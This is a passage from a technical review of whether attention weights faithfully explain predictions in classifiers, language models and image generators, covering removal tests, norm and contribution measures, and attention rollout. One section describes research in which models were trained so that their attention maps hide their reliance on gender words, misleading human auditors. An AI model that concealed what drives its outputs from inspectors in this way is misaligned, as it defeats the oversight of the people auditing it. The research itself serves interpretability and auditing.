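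Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had the disease, shuffling the attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search found few very different sets of weights that gave nearly the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these notes signal the diagnosis very reliably, and that the predicted probability falls when the model doesn't attend to them.

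### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but not the experiments with alternative weights. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them. A trained model computes its weights from the text, using parameters learned together with the rest of the model, and nobody had shown that any model would produce the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had also searched for these weights separately for each text, which allowed far more freedom than a real model has. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTMs for the binary classification tasks.

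Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a task needs attention at all by forcing the model to give every word the same weight and comparing F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On diabetes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, and on anemia from 0.938 to 0.899. On two news datasets it hardly changed (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934), and they excluded both, since learned weights that make no difference to performance can't be expected to explain it. One of the two was 20 Newsgroups, which had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study. But even on the four remaining datasets, the correlation (τ) between attention weights and gradients was only 0.37 to 0.47.

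Another test measures how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs by comparing eight models that differ only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST, but on the diabetes dataset, the weights for patients without the disease differed widely from run to run. It therefore means less that an adversarial search also found different weights there.

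The third test used the BiLSTM's attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word without context. The weights stayed fixed while this model learned the task.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
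| Taken from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights improved F1 on all four datasets, though only slightly on SST, so they are not arbitrary. High weights evidently fall on words that help to predict the label. But the test doesn't show that the BiLSTM's own output depends on those words, which a faithful explanation would require.

The adversarial BiLSTM in the last row comes from the fourth test, which answers the objection about detached weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights away:

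```
loss = TVD(predictions) − λ · KL(new weights ‖ original weights)
```

TVD is the total variation distance from above, KL is another measure of the difference between distributions, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. One set of parameters had to work for every text. On all four datasets, this training produced models whose attention weights differed from the originals by more than 0.4 on average (of a possible 0.69), with F1 scores about as high as before. Different attention maps can therefore give nearly the same predictions, but the differences were smaller than those from the separate searches. The weights transferred from the strongly divergent model used for the table did worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB.

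### Unique explanations and detached weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention may provide one of several explanations, and that another explanation doesn't make it false. Their point is sound when a prediction has more than one sufficient cause. If a review contains "awful" twice, for instance, either occurrence may suffice, and an attention map can highlight either one. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this complication, but thought that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations.

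However, "waste" and "was" are probably not two separate causes of the prediction. The BiLSTM read the whole review, so its hidden state at "was" can contain information about "waste". The two maps may therefore draw on the same word through different positions. If so, the prediction has one explanation at the level of words, but neither map reliably locates it. This interpretation doesn't require explanations to be unique, and it fits the contrast between the encoders.

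Whether detaching the weights is legitimate depends on the question. Like any ablation, the shuffling test inserts values that the model wouldn't have computed, but it is valid evidence that many predictions barely depend on how attention is distributed over fixed hidden states. It can't show that a working model would display the alternative map to a user. A trained adversary is the right test for that, but it is a different model with different hidden states, so it can't show what the original model relied on.

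### Erasing attended items until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by their influence on the prediction, regardless of which words those states represent. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. The models classified reviews and questions into five or ten classes. Some had a single attention layer over all words, and others had one layer over the words in each sentence and another over the sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer.

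Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item. When it didn't, the two items usually had similar weights. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often tiny. In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in roughly 84 to 90 percent of documents, depending on the dataset. This is partly because several sentences in a document may reveal the same information, such as the topic of a question about sports.

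A formula in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026), which concerns language models, gives the effect of this kind of removal. If o is the attention output and v_i the vector of item i, removing the item and rescaling the other weights changes the output by

```
o − o_without_i = α_i / (1 − α_i) · (v_i − o)
```

Removing item i and renormalizing the other weights changes the head's output by a_i/(1 − a_i) times the difference between v_i and that output, where a_i is the item's attention weight. The multiplier is 4 for a weight of 0.80 and about 0.18 for a weight of 0.15. But if v_i is close to the head's output, the difference is near zero, and removing the item has little effect at any weight below 1. This happens when a recurrent encoder spreads the same information over all positions.

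Serrano and Smith next removed items one at a time, in ranked order, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, a ranking by gradient (how fast the model's confidence changes with each attention weight) and a ranking by gradient times weight. Attention beat the random order. But in each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by gradient times weight was often slightly better still.

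Recurrent models with attention over hundreds of words often predicted the same class until a large fraction of the items had been removed. Models whose encoder combined only neighboring words changed class much sooner, and models without an encoder sooner still. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which agrees with the results for averaging encoders. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. They note that a change of class is a crude signal for language models, where almost any removal might change the top-ranked token. They didn't test multi-head attention.

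### Models trained to hide their reliance on certain words

The experiments so far ask whether a large weight implies a large influence. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a small weight implies a small one. They chose words that a model needs for its task and added a penalty to the training loss:

```
penalty = −λ · log(1 − total attention on the chosen words)
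```

The penalty is close to zero when the chosen words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches all of it. In one task, the model had to tell physicians from surgeons in short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made words such as "she" and "Mr." useful for the prediction. One of the models they tested was BERT, where they penalized attention from the special token whose final hidden state feeds the classifier. They also blocked attention between the chosen words and the rest of the text, so that information from the chosen words couldn't reach that token through neighboring words.

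| Task for BERT | Accuracy without the words, % | Ordinary training: accuracy, % (attention on the words) | With penalty: accuracy, % (attention on the words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 95.0 | 97.2 (13.9%) | 97.2 (below 0.001%) |
| Gender from pronouns | 72.8 | 100 (80.8%) | 99.9 (below 0.001%) |
| Review sentiment, with an irrelevant sentence added | 50.4 | 90.8 (59.0%) | 90.6 (below 0.001%) |

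The accuracy in the left-hand column is evidence that the pronouns still influence the model, because a model that had stopped using them could not reach 99.9 percent. The figures in brackets are averages over heads, but inspecting heads one by one would not reveal this influence either, because penalizing the head with the most attention on the words worked equally well. The method failed for smaller models on sentiment, where accuracy fell along with attention.

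Pruthi and colleagues found that smaller models got around the penalty in two ways. BiLSTMs moved the information to the hidden states of other words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the attention on the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still identified gender correctly in over 99 percent of cases. A model without an encoder couldn't move information between words. It instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that even a tiny attention weight had an effect.

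They also showed attention maps from the BiLSTM models to three graduate students, with 50 examples for each type of map. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions with the original attention and 0 percent with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender and had about the same accuracy. The students rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated maps at 2.67 out of 4, against 3.00 for the originals. Three people are a very small sample, but their answers were nearly unanimous.

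Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so the study doesn't show how often small weights mislead in normal models. Still, it shows that an auditor can't clear a model of bias by finding little attention on the words in question, especially if the developer knew the auditor would look.

### Accumulated attention in language models

In current language models, the link between attention and influence has become an engineering assumption. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in what is known as the KV cache. Long texts make the cache very large, so developers look for tokens to discard. A well-known method, H2O, keeps the tokens that have accumulated the most attention. *DepthKV* (2026) gives its score for token j, computed after averaging or otherwise combining the heads of a layer:

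```
importance of token j = Σ α_ij      (sum over all later positions i)
```

The total attention a token receives is the sum of its column in the attention map. Early tokens have an advantage, since in a text of 1,000 tokens the tenth receives attention from 990 later positions and the 990th from only ten. *KVCompose* (2025) states the underlying hypothesis that tokens with consistently high attention have more influence on the model's behavior.

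Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, present their experiments as a direct test of this assumption. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the central experiment, they added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all layers and heads. If attention to these function tokens carries context forward, increasing it should help the model use earlier text.

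At the largest setting, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 percent in OPT and 24 percent in the smaller Llama model. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model didn't improve significantly at any distance. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 percentage points on the paper's measure, but this result comes from two random seeds. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90, which the paper treats as a net effect of about zero.

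The experiment is only indirect evidence about accumulated attention. Dangal and Shakya increased attention rather than ranking tokens by accumulated attention or discarding any. If training has already set the weights near their best values, an increase shouldn't help even where attention matters a lot. The change was also modest. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, but after the softmax the gain was about a fifth, and they checked it only at a distance of five tokens.

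Dangal and Shakya also tested how well the models retrieve facts. Each model read four sentences with invented names, and they counted how often it ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0 percent of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5 percent. They say this is the opposite of what one would expect from attention. By their own figures, however, average attention at that distance had fallen by 89.7 percent in Llama and 81.7 percent in OPT, so the model that kept more of its attention also retrieved more facts. A better argument for their view is that both models retrieved facts more accurately as distance grew, even though attention declined, but the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

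*EpiKV* (2026) comes closer to testing the assumption behind cache eviction, because it measures token importance by intervention. In reasoning traces that led to a correct answer, the method overwrites a 32-token window, has the model answer again from the altered trace, and labels the window important if the answer changes. It then moves the window 16 tokens and repeats the test. In both model configurations where attention weights were available, a signal based on changes in the hidden state correlated with these labels more strongly than accumulated attention did, though accumulated attention was still of some use. Correlations pooled over whole traces overstate how well a signal ranks the tokens within a trace, according to *EpiKV*.

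### The most-attended tokens in image generators

Wu and Summa (2026) ran the most thorough removal test in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*. They studied Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer that turns random noise into an image over many steps. Its attention has no causal mask, and text and image tokens can attend to each other. At every step and in every head, they found the token that received the most attention on average from all positions and subtracted 10,000 from its scores, which reduces its weights to practically zero. In layer 12, where attention was most concentrated, this token had been receiving about 9.5 percent of the total.

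The experiment compared images generated with and without masking for 553 prompts, using the same random seed for both. The main outcome was CLIP-T, an automatic score for how well an image matches its prompt, and changes below 0.002 counted as negligible. Masking the top token in layer 12 changed the score by −0.0005 (95 percent confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). Masking it in three layers changed the score by 0.0009, and masking the top five tokens in layer 12 changed it by 0.0011. A smaller experiment with another generator, SDXL, also found no detectable change in the score.

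The images themselves did change. Wu and Summa measured the change with LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look and is 0 for identical images. In a comparison on 64 prompts, they masked the same tokens in all heads of layer 12.

| Tokens masked | LPIPS, most-attended tokens | LPIPS, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.436 | 0.104 |

In Wu and Summa's data, masking the most-attended token changed the image over six times as much as masking a random one, so high attention did predict how much the image changed. They conclude, however, that it doesn't reliably predict whether the model needs a token to match the prompt. Whether attention tracks influence here therefore depends on the output measured.

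CLIP-T can also miss errors in details, such as which object has which color, and the study included no human judges. With 10 or 50 tokens masked, a score trained on human preferences fell more than it did for random tokens (by 0.005 and 0.020), while CLIP-T stayed stable. In the main test the mask covered only one layer, so other layers could still use the masked token. Wu and Summa don't extend their conclusion to language models that generate text in order, where earlier work had found that disrupting attention sinks can degrade the output.

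### Correlation, causation and uniqueness

Both sides of the 2019 dispute accept that attention in BiLSTM classifiers correlates only modestly with gradients and deletion scores, but they agree less on how much this counts against attention. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reviews later work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of importance measures. Low agreement with any one of them is therefore weak evidence that attention is the measure at fault. She also cites Vashishth and colleagues, who argued that the critics had tested only one type of task and that attention explains more in others.

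The type of attention also seems to matter. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated how much information each hidden state carries about the model's output, then compared the ranking by information with the ranking by attention weight. The two rankings correlated positively and consistently when a BiLSTM was combined with additive attention, an older design that computes scores with a small neural network. They matched less well with scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use. When attention weights were close to one another, the two rankings did not match. These results are averages over a test set, and a hidden state can carry information that the model doesn't use.

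The critics have the stronger case against reading causal influence directly from an attention map. Serrano and Smith found large weights with almost no effect, and Pruthi and colleagues produced tiny weights on words that the model needed. In the defenders' favor, the most-attended item usually had more effect than a random one in the classifiers, and it had a much larger effect on the images. A map can therefore help researchers choose which tokens to test, but they have to remove or replace a token to show that it matters.

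Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that a second attention map with the same prediction doesn't refute the first. They also confirmed, using complete trained models, that such second maps exist. Two equally accurate models can thus give different maps for the same text, and on some datasets changing the random seed is enough to produce this difference. The words highlighted in one model's map therefore can't be assumed to be highlighted in the map of another model that makes the same predictions.

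## Measuring what an attended token contributes

A head's output o at one position is the sum of the projected value vectors ṽ_j, each multiplied by its attention weight α_j:

```
o = Σ_j α_j ṽ_j
```

The contribution of token j therefore depends on its weight, the length of ṽ_j, and the direction of ṽ_j relative to the output. Several measures combine the weight with one or both of the other factors. These measures use only quantities the model already computes, so they require much less computation than removing tokens one at a time.

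Suppose that hidden states have only two dimensions and that the projected value vectors for "The cat sat" are (−0.1, 0), (0, 4) and (6, 0). With the weights from the earlier example, the head's output at "sat" is

```
o = 0.80·(−0.1, 0) + 0.15·(0, 4) + 0.05·(6, 0)
  = (−0.08, 0) + (0, 0.60) + (0.30, 0)
  = (0.22, 0.60)
```

"The" receives 80 percent of the attention but shifts the output by only 0.08.

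### Weighting attention by vector length

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring a token's contribution by the norm, or length, of its weighted vector, ‖α_j ṽ_j‖. In the example, this norm-weighted attention is 0.08 for "The", 0.60 for "cat" and 0.30 for "sat". Setting a token's projected value vector to zero, with the weights unchanged, would move the head's output by the same distance.

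They applied the measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had collected. Within a head, the length of the projected value vectors typically varied by about 22 percent around the mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

Norm-weighted attention changed the interpretation of BERT's attention to separator tokens. Separators, periods, commas and the special token at the start of the text had by far the largest attention weights, but their norm-weighted attention was generally small. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that attended to them more tended to have shorter vectors for them. The correlation was weaker for the starting token (−0.34), periods and commas (−0.25), and all other tokens (−0.06).

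Clark and colleagues had suggested that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply. The separator's short vectors would let heads do this while adding very little to the hidden state. Kobayashi and colleagues see their result as support for that hypothesis, although they measured vectors and did not test what happens without the separator.

More frequent words also tended to have shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. Without special tokens and punctuation, the two correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT thus seems to reduce the contribution of common words mainly through shorter vectors, which a heat map of attention weights doesn't show.

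Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the largest norm-weighted attention. In the best layer, norm-weighting reduced the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for fast_align, a standard statistical alignment program. These error rates were measured against human alignments, so the result concerns plausibility more than faithfulness.

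*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) gives better evidence of faithfulness, because it uses sentences in which a single word determines the right answer. For example, in "Jeffrey has not passed ___ museums", the plural "museums" requires "these" instead of "this". BERT chose the right word in 96 percent of cases, so it must usually have used such cues. Attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying these cues. Norm-weighting improved the results considerably.

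### Adding direction

The lengths of vectors don't show whether the vectors reinforce or cancel one another. If two tokens add (5, 0) and (−5, 0), each has a norm-weighted attention of 5, although the two vectors sum to zero.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons for going beyond length. The vectors that attention adds up point in widely varying directions, especially in early layers. And a few outlier dimensions can dominate any measure that squares the coordinates, as ordinary vector length does. Their measure instead uses how close each weighted vector is to the output, adding up absolute differences across dimensions. They applied it to the whole attention block, but for a single head it would be

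```
contribution of j  ∝  max( 0, ‖o‖₁ − ‖o − α_j ṽ_j‖₁ )
```

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coordinates. After scaling to sum to 1, the contributions in the example are 0 for "The", 0.81 for "cat" and 0.19 for "sat". A token at right angles to the output could also score 0, so the measure doesn't distinguish a token that opposes the output from an unrelated one. Cunningham and Cirone make a similar criticism, and add that distances don't divide the output into parts that sum to a meaningful total.

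### Contribution weights

The contribution weight of Cunningham and Cirone is designed to solve both problems. It splits each weighted vector α_j ṽ_j into a part along the output o and a part at right angles to it. The signed length of the part along the output is the dot product ⟨o, α_j ṽ_j⟩ divided by ‖o‖. Dividing by ‖o‖ once more expresses it as a fraction of the output's length:

```
c_j = ⟨o, α_j ṽ_j⟩ / ‖o‖²
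```

These fractions sum to 1, because the weighted vectors sum to o:

```
Σ_j c_j = ⟨o, Σ_j α_j ṽ_j⟩ / ‖o‖² = ⟨o, o⟩ / ‖o‖² = 1
```

Unlike attention weights, these contributions can be negative. In the example, ‖o‖² is 0.22² + 0.60², or 0.4084. The dot product for "The" is 0.22 × (−0.08), or −0.0176, which gives a small negative contribution of about −0.04. The other two tokens together contribute 1.04.

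The same formula can also be written as a product of the three factors:

```
c_j = α_j · ( ‖ṽ_j‖ / ‖o‖ ) · cos(o, ṽ_j)
```

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine | Norm-weighted attention | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.34 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
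| cat | 0.15 | 6.26 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| sat | 0.05 | 9.39 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The most attended token contributes the least to the output. "Sat" has the longest vector, but the output points mostly in the direction of "cat". As a result, "sat" contributes less than a fifth as much as "cat", even though it has half the norm-weighted attention.

To cover a whole layer, Cunningham and Cirone replace o with the combined output of all heads. The contributions then sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together. A head whose output is short has a small total contribution, even though every head's attention weights sum to 1.

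A token can affect the output even if its contribution is zero. If two tokens add (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the output is (0, 1) and the first token's contribution is 0. Without the first token, the output would be (−1, 1), which points in a different direction.

The warning about outlier dimensions also applies here, because the formula divides by a squared length. If the vectors in the example had a third coordinate, equal to 40 for "sat" and 0 for the other tokens, the contribution of "sat" would rise from 0.16 to 0.92, and that of "cat" would fall from 0.88 to 0.08.

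### Weight, length and direction in Llama-3.1-8B

Cunningham and Cirone found that the three factors vary largely independently in Llama-3.1-8B. On a logarithmic scale, attention weight had a correlation of −0.29 with relative length and 0.15 with the size of the cosine. They then tested how well a linear fit using only one or two of the factors predicts contribution weights. The table gives the share of variance each fit explained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

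| Factors used | First token | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Weight × relative length | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.73 | 0.02 |

Attention weights explain less than half of the variation in contributions for tokens after the first, and almost none for the first token, which is usually an attention sink. Within each group, direction adds more than length does. When the groups are pooled, however, weight and length together explain more (0.49) than weight and direction (0.31), probably because length separates the first token, which has very large weights and a short vector, from the rest.

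The first token received 71 percent of the attention on average and contributed 14 percent of the output. The table these figures come from gives identical values for the models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so one row may be a copying error. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the first token received 63 percent of the attention and contributed 24 percent of the output. Cunningham and Cirone also claim that such tokens actively suppress information from other tokens.

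Among the remaining tokens, contributions were more concentrated than attention. In the 8-billion-parameter model, attention was on average about as spread out as an even split over 14 tokens, while contributions were about as spread out as an even split over 10.

### Faithfulness tests

Contribution weights describe the attention output exactly, but they may not identify the tokens that matter to the model's predictions. Cunningham and Cirone tested whether they do on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They used texts of at most 512 tokens from FineWeb-Edu and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

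They compared four measures:

- the attention weight, α
- norm-weighted attention, α‖ṽ‖
- norm-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output, which keeps positions with long outputs from dominating the averages
- the absolute value of the contribution weight, computed over all heads

Using the absolute value ranks tokens that strongly oppose the output highly, since removing them also changes it. Each token's score in a head was its average over all positions that could attend to it. Averaging removes the advantage early tokens have when a method sums the attention they receive.

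To measure comprehensiveness, Cunningham and Cirone set the projected value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, which should raise perplexity a lot. To measure sufficiency, they did the same with the lowest-scoring tokens, which should raise perplexity only a little. They worked through the layers in order, so that each change also affected the layers after it.

On GSM8K, contribution weights did best on both tests in all four models and at every removal rate, and attention weights did worst. Multiplying by vector length helped, dividing by the output's length helped a little more, and including direction improved the results most. The results on FineWeb-Edu were similar, except that in DeepSeek-7B the usual order of the measures appeared only after some of the highest-scoring tokens had been removed.

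For Llama-3.1-8B, they also measured accuracy on MMLU, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Winogrande (deciding what a pronoun refers to) while removing the lowest-scoring tokens. With contribution weights, they could remove more tokens before accuracy fell than with any of the other measures.

These tests remove a token by setting its value vectors to zero, so they suit measures based on those vectors. A test that deleted words from the text might rank the measures differently. Still, the tests measured perplexity or accuracy, neither of which is in the formula for contribution weights.

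The main tests also leave attention sinks in place. Cunningham and Cirone identified sinks as tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the special token at the start of the text. They argue that removing sinks, which carry almost no meaning, would distort a comparison of how well the measures find meaningful tokens.

In an appendix, they repeated the tests with sinks included. Removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, because sinks received the most attention. Removing the tokens with the largest contributions increased perplexity more gradually. They treat the collapse as a failure of attention weights. By the definition of comprehensiveness, though, a larger effect means a more faithful ranking. Attention weights therefore did better on this version of the test, because the models depended on their sinks and contribution weights ranked the sinks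 low.

Qwen3-8B has the same problem on the other test. It has several sinks, which most of the measures ranked as unimportant, and its performance dropped early as the lowest-ranked tokens were removed. Contribution weights rank meaningful tokens better than attention weights do, but removing a token with a low contribution may still hurt performance.

The results were also less stable when Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens over the whole network instead of within each layer. The curves for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B fluctuated more, and the advantage of contribution weights shrank, though it remained in most conditions. A contribution weight is a share of one layer's output, and a tenth of one layer's output may matter far more than a tenth of another's.

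### Discarding tokens from the cache

Methods for shrinking the KV cache provide separate evidence on whether value vectors improve a ranking of tokens. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) multiplies a token's attention by the sum of the absolute entries in its value vector. In two models with 7 billion parameters, this product outperformed attention alone on many of the 16 long-context tasks tested. *SelKV* (2026) also includes value vectors in its score.

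*KVCompose* is a counterexample. It found that value vectors differed in length by a factor of up to about 100, yet concluded that attention alone was a reliable score for its own compression method. Whether including vector length in the score helps may therefore depend on the rest of the method.

Discarding a token from the cache also differs from setting its value vector to zero, because discarding it makes the softmax distribute its weight among the remaining tokens. In the example, norm-weighted attention ranks "The" last, with 0.08. But if the model discards "The", the weights of "cat" and "sat" rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output changes from (0.22, 0.60) to (1.5, 3.0). The table compares the two kinds of removal.

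| Token removed | Change in output, vector set to zero | Change in output, token discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.08 | 2.72 |
| cat | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| sat | 0.30 | 0.31 |

By this second measure, "The" is the most important token, because its large weight keeps the other two tokens' weights small. *CAOTE* (2025) scores tokens by how much discarding them would change the attention output, which it computes with a closed formula. Such a score would keep "The", whereas a product of weight and length would discard it first. The appropriate score depends on the intervention whose effect it is meant to predict.

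### From one attention output to the prediction

These measures describe only what attention adds, except for the full version of Ferrando and colleagues' measure. The residual connection adds that output to a hidden state that may have a much larger norm. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of an attention block's result comes from other tokens and how much from the token's own previous state.

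| What the measure includes | Share from other tokens in BERT, % |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1 |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2 |
| The same plus the residual connection | 22.3 |
| The same plus layer normalization | 18.8 |

In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the share fell from 95.8 to 16.2 percent. A token can therefore dominate the attention output but have little effect on the hidden state.

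The feed-forward block can change the result again. In the experiment with cue words, extending norm-weighted attention to include the residual connection and normalization suggested that BERT did not use those words. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* therefore proposes Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero in all heads of a layer, leaves the queries and keys unchanged, and recomputes the layer, including the feed-forward block. The score is the cosine distance between the new and original hidden states. By this measure, BERT did use the cue words, and more clearly than the other measures indicated.

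A complete account of one layer does not show what the final prediction depends on. Suppose that no later block changes the hidden state of "sat" and that, ignoring the final normalization, the logit of "on" equals the first coordinate of that state. "Cat" accounts for 88 percent of the attention output, but its vector (0, 0.60) adds nothing to the logit. "Sat" raises the logit by 0.30, and "The" lowers it by 0.08. In a real model, later layers also transform what each head adds.

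## Tracing influence through many layers

Earlier layers mix information from other tokens into the hidden state at each position, so a large weight on position 5 in a late layer is not simply a weight on word 5. To find the words a prediction depends on, researchers can trace information back through those layers or run experiments to learn which heads' weights to trust.

### How much of a word remains at its position

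Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT. They calculated how strongly each hidden state would respond to a small change in each input token's vector, then scaled the results for each hidden state to sum to 1. After the first layer, a token's median share of the hidden state at its own position was 30.6 percent. The median fell to 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after layer 12. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an even split would have given each token less than 2 percent.

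In the first three layers, the token at each position always contributed the most to the hidden state there. In the last two layers, another token contributed more at 30 percent of positions. Most of the added context came from nearby words.

Brunner and colleagues could still usually identify the original token from the last layer's hidden states. They trained a linear map from these states back to the input vectors and picked the nearest input vector in the same text, which was the right token 93 percent of the time. Position 5 therefore still contains information about word 5, but a head that attends to it may be using other information there. An induction head, for instance, matches its query against information about the preceding token.

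### Weights that the output does not determine

Brunner and colleagues also proved that, in longer texts, different attention weights can give the same head output. In the simplest case, two tokens have the same projected value vector, so weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same output as 0.5 and 0.5.

The vectors don't have to be identical. In BERT, a head's value vectors have 64 numbers each, so at most 64 of them can be linearly independent. In a text of 128 tokens, the weights can therefore vary in at least 64 directions without changing the head's output. The requirement that weights sum to 1 can remove one direction. In general, for T tokens,

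```
free directions ≥ T − d_head − 1
```

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. The alternative weights here preserve the head's whole output vector, and therefore everything the model computes from it, whereas in Jain and Wallace's classifiers they only had to preserve a single number.

Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the remainder effective attention. In the two-token case, 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.5 and 0.5. In BERT's middle layers, the peak in attention to the separator disappeared, which agrees with the finding that separators have short value vectors there.

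However, effective attention removes only the part of the attention weights that has exactly zero effect. In texts shorter than 64 tokens it was identical to raw attention, so a token with a tiny but nonzero value vector would keep its full weight. Effective attention can also be negative. It describes only one head in one layer, and contribution weights likewise describe only one layer's attention output.

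### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention from a late layer back to the input. Their simpler method, attention rollout, averages the heads of each layer into one matrix W. It then averages W with the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results for all layers:

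```
A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I
rollout = A_last · … · A_2 · A_1
```

Take a model with two tokens, two layers and a causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) in both layers. The second token's attention weights are (0.9, 0.1) in layer 1 and (0.5, 0.5) in layer 2. Rollout for the second token is

```
layer 1:  0.5·(0.9, 0.1) + 0.5·(0, 1) = (0.45, 0.55)
layer 2:  0.5·(0.5, 0.5) + 0.5·(0, 1) = (0.25, 0.75)
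rollout:  0.25·(1, 0) + 0.75·(0.45, 0.55) ≈ (0.59, 0.41)
```

The first token influences the second position by two routes. Layer 2 takes it directly from position 1, which contributes 0.25. Layer 1 has also mixed it into position 2 with a weight of 0.45, and layer 2 keeps three quarters of that, which adds 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.34. The total is about 0.59, whereas the layer-2 attention map alone shows an even split between the two positions.

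Rollout's result depends heavily on the weight given to the residual connection. Without that connection, rollout would give (0.95, 0.05). Kobayashi and colleagues found that only about a fifth of an attention block's output in BERT came from other tokens, which suggests that a weight of 0.5 is too low for the residual connection. With 0.8 for the identity matrix and 0.2 for attention, rollout gives (0.26, 0.74), and the second token becomes the more important one.

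The other method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A route can carry no more than its narrowest section, and an algorithm finds the largest total flow from a late position to each input token. In the example, the first token gets 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70 and the second gets 0.55. These values don't sum to 1, because the algorithm computes each flow separately. Attention flow is also much slower on long texts, since doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by about 4 for rollout and 16 for flow, by Abnar and Zuidema's estimates.

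They tested both methods on a small transformer with six layers and no causal mask, which had to predict whether a sentence's next verb would be singular or plural. They measured each token's importance by replacing the token with a placeholder and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlations between each method's scores and these measurements.

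| Attention from | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Layer 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Layer 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

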